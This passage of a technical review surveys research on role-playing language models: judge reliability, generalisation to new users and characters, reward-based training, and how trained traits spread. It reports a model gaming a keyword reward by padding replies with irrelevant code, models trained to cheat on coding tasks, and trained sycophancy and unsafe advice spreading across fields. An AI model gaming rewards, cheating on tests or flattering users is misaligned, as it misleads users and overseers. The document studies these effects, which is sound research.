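Much of the problem seems to arise late in training. OLMo's developers have published versions from several stages, so Jun and colleagues could compare the model before and after preference training. This stage trains the model to favour answers people liked over ones they rejected. It raised the fidelity score slightly for moral characters, from 15.88 to 16.67, but cut it for immoral ones from 13.44 to 7.01.

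### Amplifying what the model holds back

The remedy that Jun and colleagues tested needs no further training. It works on the logits, the scores that a model gives every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. The software runs the model twice for each token, once with the full profile and once with a cleaned copy from which a classifier has removed the immoral fields. It then exaggerates the difference:

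$$\tilde{\ell} = \ell_{\text{full}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{full}} - \ell_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\ell_{\text{full}}$ and $\ell_{\text{clean}}$ are the logits from the two runs and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Jun and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$.

Suppose a menacing word has a logit of 2 under the full profile and a polite word has a logit of 3, so the polite word is about 2.7 times as likely. Under the cleaned profile, the menacing word's logit is 1 and the polite word's is 3. The formula raises the menacing word's logit to $2 + (2 - 1) = 3$ and leaves the polite word's at 3, which makes them equally likely. Words that do not depend on the immoral fields keep their original logits.

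Fidelity for immoral characters rose from 6.39 to 14.38 with Qwen3 8B and from 15.78 to 24.38 with Mistral Small. The overall gap between moral and immoral characters shrank from 6.00 to 4.50 points with Qwen and from 5.89 to 2.22 with Mistral. Fidelity for moral characters rose about two points with Qwen and fell less than one point with Mistral.

The method roughly doubles the computation for each token and requires access to the logits. It also made unsafe content more common, though still rare. A safety classifier flagged 0.69% of the immoral characters' lines with Qwen, up from 0.30%, and 0.50% with Mistral, up from 0.22%. These rates are for single lines in conversations between models, and a user who deliberately steers a villain could get worse results.

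### Can a judge tell who is speaking?

Almost all of these scores come from automatic judges. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PersonaEval* that a judge should at least be able to recognise a character before rating how well a model plays one. In their test, the judge sees two consecutive lines of dialogue, the name of the first speaker, and profiles of four candidates, and must choose who spoke the second line.

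Most of the 28,565 questions come from the novels in CoSER's collection. The rest come from Chinese screenplays and from videos in which experts explain a subject at five levels, from child to fellow expert. For the novels and screenplays, the wrong candidates are the characters whose profiles most resemble the right character's. Zhou and colleagues dropped very short replies and any question for which the model Qwen-max assigned more than 50% confidence to the right answer.

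| Judge | Right answer first | Right answer in the top two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o | 40.9% | 83.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 91.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 62.0% | 91.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.8% | 90.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 92.6% |

Twenty students, half of them doing doctorates, averaged 90.8%. GPT-3.5 judged Character-LLM and Neeko, and GPT-4o judged OpenCharacter, CoSER and Beyond Dialogue. Much of the evidence on role-playing models therefore comes from the two weakest judges in this table.

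People and models were not scored on the same set of questions, so the comparison between them is indirect. The students answered only 50 questions, all of which DeepSeek-R1 had got wrong with high confidence, which makes their score more impressive. The filtering also means a judge would do better on ordinary dialogue than these figures suggest. Some questions are faulty. One lists both "Huck Finn" and "Huckleberry Finn" as candidates, and another marks Tywin Lannister as the speaker although Zhou and colleagues' own explanation supports Tyrion.

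One mistake involved a scene in which Harry Potter wonders why Ron does not understand, and the reply tells Harry that he is getting obsessed with Malfoy. A June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave Hermione a 75% chance of being the speaker and Ron 10%, because the reply seemed too measured for Ron, but J. K. Rowling wrote the line for Ron. A judge with such a fixed idea of a character could penalise a faithful performance and reward a caricature. DITTO's identity scores could also reward caricature, since a model can make a character easy to recognise by exaggerating the character's best-known habits.

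Most judges, however, have a slightly different task from recognising a speaker. A PersonaGym judge, for example, is given the persona the model is playing and only has to rate the answer. *RoleRMBench & RoleRM* (Ding, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to that task by measuring how often a judge picks the same one of two replies as human annotators. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-4o matched the annotators' choice 69.1% of the time, GPT-5 67.6% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 65.2%.

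CharacterEval's reward model, which Peng and Chen relied on, scored only 61.1%. Ding and colleagues' reward model, trained on human rankings of role-play replies, reached 88.3%. Judge models can therefore be trained to match human preferences much more closely, though this one may partly reflect the tastes of its developers' annotators.

### When judged rankings hold up

The usual defence of automatic judges is that they rank models much as people do, even if they are often wrong about single answers. Several studies from 2026 support this. In *From Facts to Insights* (2026), two people and GPT-5.1 rated answers to 200 questions. GPT-5.1's scores correlated with theirs at 0.82 and 0.84, nearly as high as the 0.88 between the two people. *EvolvingWorld* (2026) reports that its judge agreed with the majority of three people in 90% to 100% of comparisons, depending on which quality of the portrayal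 was being judged. But its 60 simulations covered three pairs of models, and a pair such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4o is easier to rank than two models of similar ability.

Human raters also saw a gain from training. In *Improving General Role-Playing Agents via Psychology-Grounded Reasoning and Role-Aware Policy Optimization*, five doctoral candidates compared performances of scenes from CoSER. They preferred the trained models to the untrained ones 70% of the time, which agrees with the automatic scores.

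Averaging poor individual judgments can produce a good ranking. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which studies models' own personalities rather than role-play, found that judges' scores for single answers correlated with people's at only 0.14 to 0.60, but agreement was substantially better on each model's average. The three judges in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Scripts Generation for Enhancing Imperfect-Information Reasoning in Murder Mystery Games* (2026) agreed only moderately with one another on role-play, but their mean score ranked answers much as people did.

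A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose people would prefer model A to model B on a share $p$ of the questions, and the judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of them. If its errors are random, the judge prefers A on a share

$$pa + (1-p)(1-a)$$

With $p = 0.6$ and GPT-4o's 69% for $a$, the judge would pick A on about 54% of questions. It would put A ahead overall about 86% of the time with 200 questions, and about 99% of the time with 1,000.

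Adding questions does not help when the judge's errors all favor the same model. If a bias toward B's style also lowers A's share by five percentage points, to 49%, a longer test makes the wrong ranking more certain. Something like this may have happened when GPT-4o rated its own scenes above CoSER 70B's, while people clearly preferred CoSER 70B's.

Jun and colleagues had people rate a sample of their characters from 1 to 5, with one person scoring each performance. In the CoSER scenes, moral characters averaged 3.19 and immoral ones 2.69 with Qwen3 8B. With Mistral Small, the averages were 3.63 and 3.39. Known and unknown characters differed by no more than 0.11 in either test. The human ratings showed the same pattern as GPT-4o's, so the pattern is unlikely to come from bias in GPT-4o's judging.

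## Measuring what is lost on new characters and new users

Jun and colleagues found that general-purpose models play invented characters about as well as famous ones, but they did not test any model trained for role-play. In December 2025, Li and colleagues fine-tuned eleven Qwen and Llama models for role-play on the same conversations, then measured how much worse the models performed when the characters, the users or the structure of the conversation changed. They also derived a formula for the largest loss such a change could cause.

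### One training set, eleven changes

The benchmark, RPGBench, starts from short user personas in PersonaChat, an older collection of casual conversations. A language model suggests characters that each user might enjoy talking to, then uses a web search to expand each character's description from about 60 words to about 180. It also writes a four-turn conversation between the user and the character. The user's last question must be one that the character can answer well only by considering both the user's persona and its own profile.

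In the training conversations, the characters are real people, such as musicians and historical figures, and the users have personas written in English. Each group of tests changes one of these conditions.

| Part of RPGBench | Conversations | Users | Characters | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 5,274 | 937 | 2,140 | |
| Same conditions | 2,637 | 861 | 1,451 | Nothing |
| New users | 4,860 | 4,860 | 736 | German, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese or Korean background |
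| New characters | 5,934 | 975 | 4,541 | Fictional characters from literature, film, theatre or games |
| New conversations | 1,340 | 518 | 509 | Two conversations merged into eight turns, or a word changed in the last question |

One user in the training data likes paddle boarding, has visited every US state except Alaska, and talks to Yiruma, a South Korean pianist. The test with new characters pairs the same user with Captain Elara Voss, who explores space and the deep sea. Her profile lists her source as "Literature" without naming a book, so she may be newly invented, like Eleanor Whitfield. One of the tests with new users pairs Yiruma with a German who plays the piano and records the sounds of nature. Another test changes one word, so that the paddle boarder plans a poetry blog instead of a travel blog, and the reply should change to match.

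The tests with new users also change the language and the persona's length and format. The paddle boarder's persona is five short English sentences, while the German user's is a long description in German under six headings, and the whole conversation is in German. A model might understand the German user perfectly and still lose marks for clumsy German. Testing it with a German user who writes in English would separate its understanding of the user from its skill in German.

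The tests with new characters also change two things at once, because the characters are both unseen and fictional. RPGBench has no test with unseen real people.

The 2,637 test conversations under unchanged conditions were probably part of the training data, though the paper does not say so. They number exactly half of the training set, and they are not counted separately in the total of 17,408 conversations that Li and colleagues report, which is the sum of the training set and the three groups of tests under changed conditions. If they were in the training data, memorization may have raised the score under unchanged conditions, and the losses measured against that score would look larger than they are.

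### From shared information to a score

In a first experiment, three judge models compared each reply with the reference reply, and Li and colleagues averaged the results into a win rate. Win rates generally fell further the more the test data differed from the training data. But a win rate does not show how much of a fall comes from the user and how much from the character, so they looked for a measure they could analyse mathematically.

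They took it from Oh, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs Under Distribution Shifts*, who had studied models that read both images and text. It is based on mutual information, which measures how much a reply depends on the input:

$$I(P_{XY})=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(x,y)}{P(x)\,P(y)}\right]$$

Here $x$ is the input (the user's persona, the character's profile and the conversation so far), $y$ is the reply, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. If the reply is the same for every input, the mutual information is 0. If the input determines which of four equally common replies is right, the mutual information is $\ln 4$, or about 1.39 nats. A model that ignores the profile would therefore tend to score lower.

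Mutual information alone is a poor way to compare two sets of data. Replies about medicine, for example, use a narrower range of words than replies about everything, so even perfect answers have less information to share with the questions. Oh and colleagues therefore subtract the mutual information of the reference replies. They call the result effective mutual information, or EMI:

$$\mathrm{EMI}(P)=I(P_{XY_\theta})-I(P_{XY})$$

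where $Y_\theta$ stands for the model's replies and $Y$ for the reference replies. The loss, called EMID, is the difference between training conditions $P$ and test conditions $Q$:

$$\mathrm{EMID}=\mathrm{EMI}(P)-\mathrm{EMI}(Q)$$

Suppose the reference replies have a mutual information of 2.0 under training conditions and 1.0 under test conditions, while the model's replies have 1.9 and 0.7. The model's mutual information falls by 1.2, but 1.0 of that comes from the data, as the drop in the reference figure shows. The model's EMI, which is its mutual information minus the reference's, falls only 0.2, from −0.1 to −0.3.

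To calculate any of this, one needs an estimate of how probable each reply is. With $N$ conversations, the estimate of mutual information is

$$\hat I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid x_i)-\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\log p(y_j\mid x_i)$$

The first term measures how well replies fit their own conversations, and the second measures how well they fit random ones. If Yiruma's reply about lakes and melodies would suit any other character just as well, the two terms are almost equal and the estimate is close to zero.

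### Why the measure needs a reasoning step

When Li and colleagues estimated EMI directly on role-play, it had a correlation of only 0.12 with win rates. They think the input is too mixed for a direct estimate, since a persona, a profile and a conversation affect the reply in different ways.

They therefore added a step in which a language model first writes notes on what a good reply should contain. In one example, a user who works in a hospital and loves punk rock is talking to Friedrich Nietzsche. According to the notes, the reply should connect the user's job with their love of punk, draw on Nietzsche's idea of strength through adversity, and use his contrasts and metaphors. The estimate then uses $p(y\mid x,r)$, where $r$ is the notes. The resulting measures are R-EMI and R-EMID, with the R for reasoning.

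Two copies of Qwen3 8B produce the estimate. One writes the notes, and the other uses them to assign a probability to the reference reply. The two train in turn, and the first is rewarded when its notes raise that probability. With this method, the correlation with win rates rose to 0.78. The correlation with the drop in win rates rose from 0.11 to 0.46, so R-EMID still accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in that drop. Scoring 1,500 replies with R-EMID took 22 minutes on one A100 chip and cost about $0.54, compared with four hours and $6.75 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.

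The notes are defined as depending only on the input, but the published prompt for writing them also contains the reference reply. If the model is also given that reply during scoring, its notes can reveal it. Under training conditions, the notes and the alternating training together lowered the perplexity of the reference replies from 6.27 to 4.85, and some of that improvement could come from notes that reveal the reply.

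Mutual information measures dependence, not quality. In theory, a model that always answered questions meant for Beethoven as Cleopatra, and questions meant for Cleopatra as Beethoven, would lose no mutual information. In practice, the estimate should detect a mistake this crude, because the model that supplies the probabilities learned from the reference replies. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that their measure covers only a reply's relevance to its input.

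### The upper bound

Li and colleagues derive this limit on the loss:

$$\text{R-EMID}\;\leq\;\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{3}}\;\hat H\sum_{z\in\{u,a,d\}}\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P_{X_z}\,\|\,Q_{X_z})}\;+\;8\Delta^{1/4}$$

Here $u$ is the user's persona, $a$ is the character (called the agent in the paper) and $d$ is the dialogue so far. User personas have the distribution $P_{X_u}$ in the training data and $Q_{X_u}$ in the test.

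$D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. It compares each of them with their average $M$:

$$D_{\mathrm{JS}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)$ is the average of $\log(P/M)$ over samples from $P$. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and $\ln 2$, about 0.69, for distributions with nothing in common.

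$\hat H$ measures uncertainty. It is the largest value, over all inputs, of the entropy of the right reply (how unpredictable it is) plus the entropy of the model's reply. $\Delta$ measures how far the model's replies as a whole differ from the reference replies. It is the sum of two bounds on the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, one for training conditions and one for test conditions. The formula assumes that the right reply to a given input is the same in training and testing.

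Suppose the divergence is 0.25 for users, 0.04 for characters and 0.09 for dialogues, and that $\hat H$ is 2. The square roots are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, which add up to 1, so the first term is

$$0.816\times 2\times 1\approx 1.63$$

If the model imitates the reference replies very well, $\Delta$ might be 0.01. The second term is then

$$8\times 0.01^{1/4}\approx 8\times 0.316\approx 2.53$$

and the limit is about 4.16. The term that has nothing to do with new users or characters contributes more than half of it. Even if nothing changed between training and test, the formula would allow a loss of 2.53. Because of the fourth root, a better model hardly helps: with a $\Delta$ of one in a million, the second term is still 0.25.

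The largest loss for ordinary fine-tuning in the main results is 0.32, for Llama 3 8B with Chinese users, so a bound of 4.16 would be too loose to be useful in practice. Li and colleagues admit that the bound is "not quite tight in theory".

The estimated bounds they plot have the opposite problem: they are too low. They run from about 0.10 to 0.125, well below that loss of 0.32, so they cannot be real upper limits. The formula gives 0.125 only if $\Delta$ is less than one ten-millionth, so the calculation presumably puts some of the quantities on a different scale.

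To obtain separate terms for users, characters and dialogues, Li and colleagues also drop the part of the divergence that comes from changes in how these are combined. Suppose that pianists talk to Yiruma and physicists to Newton in the training data, but in use pianists talk to Newton and physicists to Yiruma. The user and character terms are both zero because the users and characters are the same as before, although every pairing is new. The dropped quantities are never negative, so leaving them out can only lower the result. Li and colleagues justify this by arguing that such dependencies stay much the same, since people generally ask about things connected with themselves.

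Across models and tests, the estimates correlated with the measured losses at 0.51, so they give some idea of which changes are riskier, but not of how much a model will lose.

### New users or new characters

These are the estimates for Qwen3 4B after ordinary supervised fine-tuning, in four of the tests:

| Test | Divergence of users | Divergence of characters | Divergence of dialogues | Estimated bound |
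|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese users | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.115 |
| German users | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.113 |
| Characters from literature | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.109 |
| One word changed | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.101 |

Li and colleagues conclude that new users carry the greatest risk, and the win rates of their eleven models also fell most with new users. They suggest that different users choose different characters and, in turn, talk about different things. RPGBench shows little sign that new users choose different characters. The divergence of characters is 0.22 with Chinese or German users, about the same as the 0.21 when only one word of the conversation changes. The dialogues did change, but they were also in a different language.

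Based on the R-EMI scores (higher is better), language seems to explain much of the risk. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3 8B scored −0.052 under training conditions, −0.065 with German users, −0.145 with Korean users, −0.206 with Japanese users and −0.373 with Chinese users. Qwen3 4B, from a Chinese company, scored −0.118 with Chinese users. Its average over all five groups of new users was −0.076, slightly better than its −0.083 with new characters. Which of the two risks is larger therefore depends on the model, and new users may not be the main danger for a developer whose users all write in English.

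The result for new characters matters more to someone who wants a model to play Eleanor Whitfield. Nearly all of what the models learned from 2,140 real people carried over to unseen fictional characters, on whom Qwen scored only 0.016 lower and Llama 0.007 lower than on real people. When Li and colleagues gave the same base models five similar training conversations in the prompt instead of fine-tuning them, the models scored −0.331 and −0.541 on those characters.

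This is some of the best evidence that training on many characters generalises, but it has limits. The base models had no training as assistants, so they had more room to improve than an assistant, which might gain much less from the same fine-tuning. Language models wrote the replies in both the training and test data from the same prompt, so some of what carried over may be the general style of those replies. Every model trained on thousands of characters, so the study does not show what happens to a model trained only on Beethoven.

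### More conversations with the same people

Li and colleagues then compared ways of training the two base models. The table shows the trained models' R-EMI scores, averaged over the five groups of new users and the four kinds of new character.

| Training | Qwen3 4B: same conditions | New users | New characters | Llama 3 8B: same conditions | New users | New characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
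| Supervised fine-tuning | −0.067 | −0.076 | −0.083 | −0.052 | −0.176 | −0.059 |
| With added conversations | −0.090 | −0.068 | −0.089 | −0.079 | −0.167 | −0.060 |
| With reinforcement learning | −0.050 | −0.063 | −0.056 | −0.034 | −0.177 | −0.046 |
| With copied reasoning | −0.121 | −0.135 | −0.123 | −0.107 | −0.170 | −0.086 |
| With copied reasoning and reinforcement learning | −0.196 | −0.222 | −0.178 | −0.272 | −0.241 | −0.216 |

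Adding conversations, usually called data augmentation, made no reliable difference. For each original example, Qwen3 235B imagined three other ways the same user and character might talk, and wrote new dialogues from these ideas. This added about 3,000 conversations to the original 5,000 but left the number of characters at 2,140. The result therefore does not contradict OpenCharacter, which credits its success to a large and varied set of synthetic characters.

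The two results are therefore compatible. Li and colleagues added conversations with characters already in the training data, which did not help the model play new ones, while OpenCharacter trained on new characters. The comparison does not confirm OpenCharacter's claim about variety, because Li and colleagues did not try adding 3,000 conversations with 3,000 new characters. They attribute their poor result to not knowing in advance which characters would be in the test. OpenCharacter did not design its characters around the test personas either, so adding varied characters without that knowledge might still be worthwhile.

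### Rewarding replies instead of copying them

Reinforcement learning beat ordinary fine-tuning in ten of twelve tests with Qwen and eight of twelve with Llama. It helped especially with new characters, but made no difference to Llama's average with new users. The improvements are small, and the paper gives no margins of error.

Most of these role-play projects use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same input, and the software gives each one a reward. It then compares each reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

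$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mathrm{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

where $G$ is the number of replies. Training raises the probability of replies with a positive $A_i$ and lowers that of replies with a negative one. If one reply out of four earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the good reply gets an $A_i$ of about 1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that input.

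Choosing the reward is difficult because a character can answer most questions in many acceptable ways. Li and colleagues used the base model from before fine-tuning to score replies. They gave it the profile, a reference reply and the new reply, told it to treat the reference as a 100% match with the user and the character, and asked what percentage the new reply deserved. The reward depended on the probability that the base model would answer "100%".

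The results depend heavily on how training uses this reward. In another experiment, the fine-tuned model wrote five replies to each input and then trained in the ordinary way on the one that scored highest on the same reward. Qwen's average over all the tests fell to −0.722, compared with −0.041 for reinforcement learning.

Another method, apparently designed to make models use the profile, trained them to prefer the reference reply to one written from a prompt that described both the user and the character as unknown. It also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, averaging −0.253 for Qwen and −0.489 for Llama, so teaching a model to avoid generic replies evidently isn't enough to make it write good specific ones.

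### RAIDEN-R1 and its keywords

*RAIDEN-R1* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) avoids needing a judge during training by asking questions with checkable answers. In one example, the user remembers that the character comes from Fujian province and asks which city. A reply that contains "Fuzhou" earns a reward of 1, and any other reply earns 0. When several wordings are right, a language model writes a short program that accepts alternatives such as the city's nickname. A second reward checks the format. The team had to require at least 70% of the text to be in Chinese because the model being trained had learned to surround the keyword with irrelevant material such as computer code.

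A keyword reward trains a model to use the profile much more strongly than supervised fine-tuning does. In supervised fine-tuning, a wrong birthplace barely raises the loss because it is one word in a long reply, but with a keyword reward the whole reply gets no reward.

The team at Tencent trained Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on 2,000 examples, half of them from the training part of an existing benchmark called RAIDEN. The other half were mostly questions that the model had answered wrongly, which avoids groups in which every reply earns the same reward. Claude 3.5 judged the results. These are the percentages of correct replies:

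| Ability | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning on the same data | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts in the profile | 86.6 | 77.2 | 88.0 |
| Memory of the conversation | 80.3 | 86.9 | 88.7 |
| Handling claims that contradict the profile | 84.8 | 71.2 | 81.4 |
| Staying within what the character knows | 62.8 | 42.7 | 51.4 |
| Developing a topic | 37.3 | 7.5 | 35.8 |
| Changing the topic | 86.8 | 15.8 | 84.2 |

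The rewards covered only the first two abilities, which improved, while the other four got worse. Wang and colleagues describe the model's performance on these four as comparable to before, but the share of replies that stayed within the character's knowledge fell by more than 11 points. Staying within that knowledge is the ability most closely connected with character hallucination. Rewarding a model for supplying a keyword may teach it to answer every question.

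Supervised fine-tuning on the same examples did far more damage than reinforcement learning. The team suggests that the older replies in the training data were worse in style than what the model could already write, and supervised fine-tuning made it copy them in full, including their style. Reinforcement learning rewarded only the part that mattered and left the rest of the model's behaviour mostly unchanged.

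The RAIDEN-R1 results show that training with rewards can do less harm than training the model to copy examples. They do not separate characters seen in training from new ones, so they do not show that what the model learned carries over to new characters. The method also depended on the choice of model, since training was unstable with the 7B version.

Character-R1 (Tang et al., 2026) extends the idea to replies without a keyword. It rewards a correct analysis of the character's state of mind and overlap with a reference reply. It also normalises rewards by character, so that differences between characters do not destabilise training.

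### Should a character think before speaking?

Models that write out their reasoning before they answer do better at mathematics, so several teams have tried the same for role-play. But a model trained to solve problems also reasons about role-play as a problem to solve. *Thinking in Character* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two typical failures: the model loses track of its role while working on the task, or it reasons in a stiff, formal style that affects the reply.

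Role-aware reasoning has two stages. First, a strong reasoning model answers questions from RoleBench, prompted to think from the character's point of view, using the character's emotions, experiences, opinions and motives. Supervised fine-tuning then trains Llama 3 8B to reproduce both the thoughts and the replies.

The second stage teaches the model to vary its style of thought. The strong model handles some scenes that call for logical analysis and others that call for vivid conversation, each in a factual style and in one based on the character's knowledge. When the style suits the scene, the result is a good example $y^+$, and when it does not, it is a bad example $y^-$. Training minimises

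$$-\log\sigma\big(\pi(y^+\mid x)-\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi$ is the score the model gives to an example and $\sigma$ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the good example. Unlike in GRPO, the model learns from a fixed set of pairs and does not try out replies of its own.

On CharacterBench, ordinary fine-tuning on RoleBench scored 3.19 out of 5, plain copied reasoning scored 3.57, and role-aware reasoning scored 3.69. The first stage of role-aware reasoning alone scored 3.60. Forcing the model trained on plain copied reasoning to think for longer lowered its score to 3.05.

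Li and colleagues, however, found that copied reasoning made models worse in nearly every condition. RAIDEN-R1's developers got a similar result when they trained their model on 10,000 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 supplied the reasoning and Claude 3.5 used it to write the replies. The model's score for facts in the profile fell from 86.6% to 71.7%, and its score for memory of the conversation fell from 80.3% to 53.8%, although it became better at developing and changing topics.

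A test in *Thinking in Character* helps explain the disagreement. Tang and colleagues had the model trained on plain copied reasoning reply without thinking first, and it still scored 3.49. About four fifths of its advantage over ordinary fine-tuning therefore did not depend on thinking. The strong model had written new replies as well as the reasoning, and those replies were probably better than RoleBench's short answers from 2023. Li and colleagues appear to have kept the original replies and added only the reasoning, so their models had no better replies to learn from.

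Li and colleagues also used a different kind of reasoning trace, a checklist for a good reply with headings such as tone and continuity, rather than a character's thoughts. Their result is a reason to be wary of copying another model's planning notes, but they did not directly test role-aware reasoning.

Reasoning that a model develops on its own looks more promising. In RAIDEN-R1, a model trained only with rewards began to reason in the first person as the character, using about 30 tokens per reply. One user congratulated a character on winning 385 Employee of the Month awards when the profile said 374. The model detected the mistake in its reasoning, but its reply accepted the compliment without correcting the number.

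Li and colleagues also trained a model to improve its reasoning and its replies in turn. This method had the best average of all their methods, at −0.026 with Qwen and −0.058 with Llama, and it did best with new characters on both. However, they had developed it for the two models that calculate R-EMI, so the method and the measure may favour the same kind of reply. An independent test, such as CharacterBench or a panel of human raters, would show whether the characters had become more convincing.

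## What training on one character does to the rest of the model

So far, this report has used "generalisation" to mean that a model trained on some characters can play others. Researchers also use the word when a trained trait appears in tasks unrelated to the training. For example, a model trained to flatter people who ask about their health may start flattering people who ask about their car's brakes. The flattery could also appear in the lines it writes for Eleanor Whitfield, even if the training made it no better at playing her.

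### Three characters, three fields

*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* tested this with an evil, a sycophantic and a hallucinating character. The team had GPT-5 answer 6,000 questions in each of three fields (health, careers and car maintenance) as each character. One user's right ankle ached after cold showers. The evil character hoped it would get worse and suggested ignoring it. The sycophantic one called the user's powers of observation brilliant, then recommended a doctor. The hallucinating one diagnosed "Thermal Vascular Dysrhythmia" and prescribed enchanted copper anklets.

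The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 14B Instruct on these answers for three epochs, using one character and one field at a time. The training examples contained only the question and the answer, without GPT-5's instruction to play a character, so the model had no indication that it was playing a part.

GPT-4.1 mini then scored how strongly each reply showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Rather than take the judge's single most likely number, the team averaged over all the numbers it might have given:

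$$\text{trait score}=\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{100} s\,p_s}{\sum_{s=0}^{100} p_s}$$

where $p_s$ is the probability that the judge gives the score $s$. If it puts 60% on a score of 80, 20% on 90 and the rest on words that are not scores, the result is $(48+18)/0.8$, or 82.5.

In both models, all three characters persisted in fields they had not been trained in. The evil trait spread less, scoring well below sycophancy and hallucination. But the judge had different instructions for each trait, so scores may not be comparable across traits, and part of the difference could come from the scoring.

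The team argues that the models had learned a disposition rather than a set of wrong answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on advice that was incorrect but not malicious. These models showed almost no malice, which is hardly surprising because the comparison data contained none. The spread from one field to another is better evidence for a disposition, because a model cannot answer a question about a gearbox by repeating bad advice about ankles.

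### Predicting the spread

A fairer way to compare traits is to ask how often each one appears outside its training field, given how often it appears inside it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, did this for unsafe advice and sycophancy with five models from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Falcon families. They varied the amount of data, the learning rate, the number of epochs and other settings, and found that the two rates followed roughly the same line for all the models:

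$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

$p_{\text{in}}$ is the share of replies that show the trait in the training field, and $p_{\text{out}}$ is the share in another field. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope $\beta$ measures how closely $p_{\text{out}}$ follows $p_{\text{in}}$ after this conversion.

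For sycophancy, the two rates were almost equal. For example, a model that flattered 80% of the people who asked about law would flatter about 80% of those who asked about money or sport. Unsafe advice generally spread less, a result that does not depend on comparing scores for different traits. This agrees with the weaker spread of the evil character, although unsafe advice is not quite the same as open malice.

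The line also predicted the behaviour of models the researchers had left out of the fit. It typically explained 94% of the variation in $p_{\text{out}}$ on the transformed scale for sycophancy and 67% for unsafe advice.

Training more gently, with a lower learning rate or fewer epochs, did not help much, because it reduced the spread mainly by teaching the model less of the trait. Restricting the training to a few layers of the network did change the slope for unsafe advice. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on medical questions and tested them on do-it-yourself questions, the slope was 0.63 if they changed only the first three layers and 0.37 if they changed only the last three.

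Suppose that $\alpha$ is −0.5 in both cases (an invented figure) and that 90% of the medical answers are unsafe, which corresponds to a z-score of 1.28. The first slope gives $0.63\times1.28-0.5=0.31$, or 62% unsafe do-it-yourself answers. The second gives −0.03, or 49%. If only half of the medical answers are unsafe, both slopes give 31%, so changing the later layers helps only once the model has learned the trait well. Changing those layers made no difference to sycophancy.

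### When a trait stays with its prompt

Role-play training usually puts the character in the prompt, but a case at OpenAI shows that a trained trait can also appear when the prompt doesn't ask for it. ChatGPT users could select a "Nerdy" personality, which worked through a hidden prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the reward used to train this personality happened to favour metaphors with goblins and gremlins.

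The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. That is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT, so the habit was mostly limited to responses with the Nerdy prompt. But during training, goblins also became more common in replies without that prompt, by nearly the same proportion. Later supervised fine-tuning used some of the model's replies, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and it mentioned goblins even though it never had a Nerdy personality.

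Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied what determines whether a trait trained under one prompt also appears under others. They fine-tuned two base models on each combination of four habits, one of which was mentioning goblins, and 15 prompts, producing 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they measured how much more often the habit appeared under the training prompt than under other prompts.

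Their explanation is that a model's default character, the Assistant, influences all the others. If the training prompt produces a character close to the default, training changes the default too, and the habit spreads. To test this, they measured how far the model's internal activity under each prompt was, before training, from its activity under the default prompt, which gives no instructions. The greater the distance, the more the habit stayed limited to its training prompt. The correlation was 0.72 for Qwen3 4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

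A second experiment supports a causal link. Researchers first used ordinary web text to train a model to answer under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no instructions. They then trained it to cheat on coding tasks under that prompt. When they skipped the first step, the model cheated 18.5 percentage points more often under the mentor prompt than under others. The first step eliminated this difference.

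This would explain why the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating characters spread readily. Their training examples had no character prompt, so whatever the models learned became part of their default behavior. A prompt such as "act like Beethoven" is presumably further from the default, so Beethoven's temper should spread less, though nobody has tested this on a role-playing model.

Zhao and colleagues also found a way to contain a habit. They add a penalty to the training loss whenever the model's answers under the default prompt move away from what they were before training:

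$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x,s_0;\theta_0)\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid x,s_0;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

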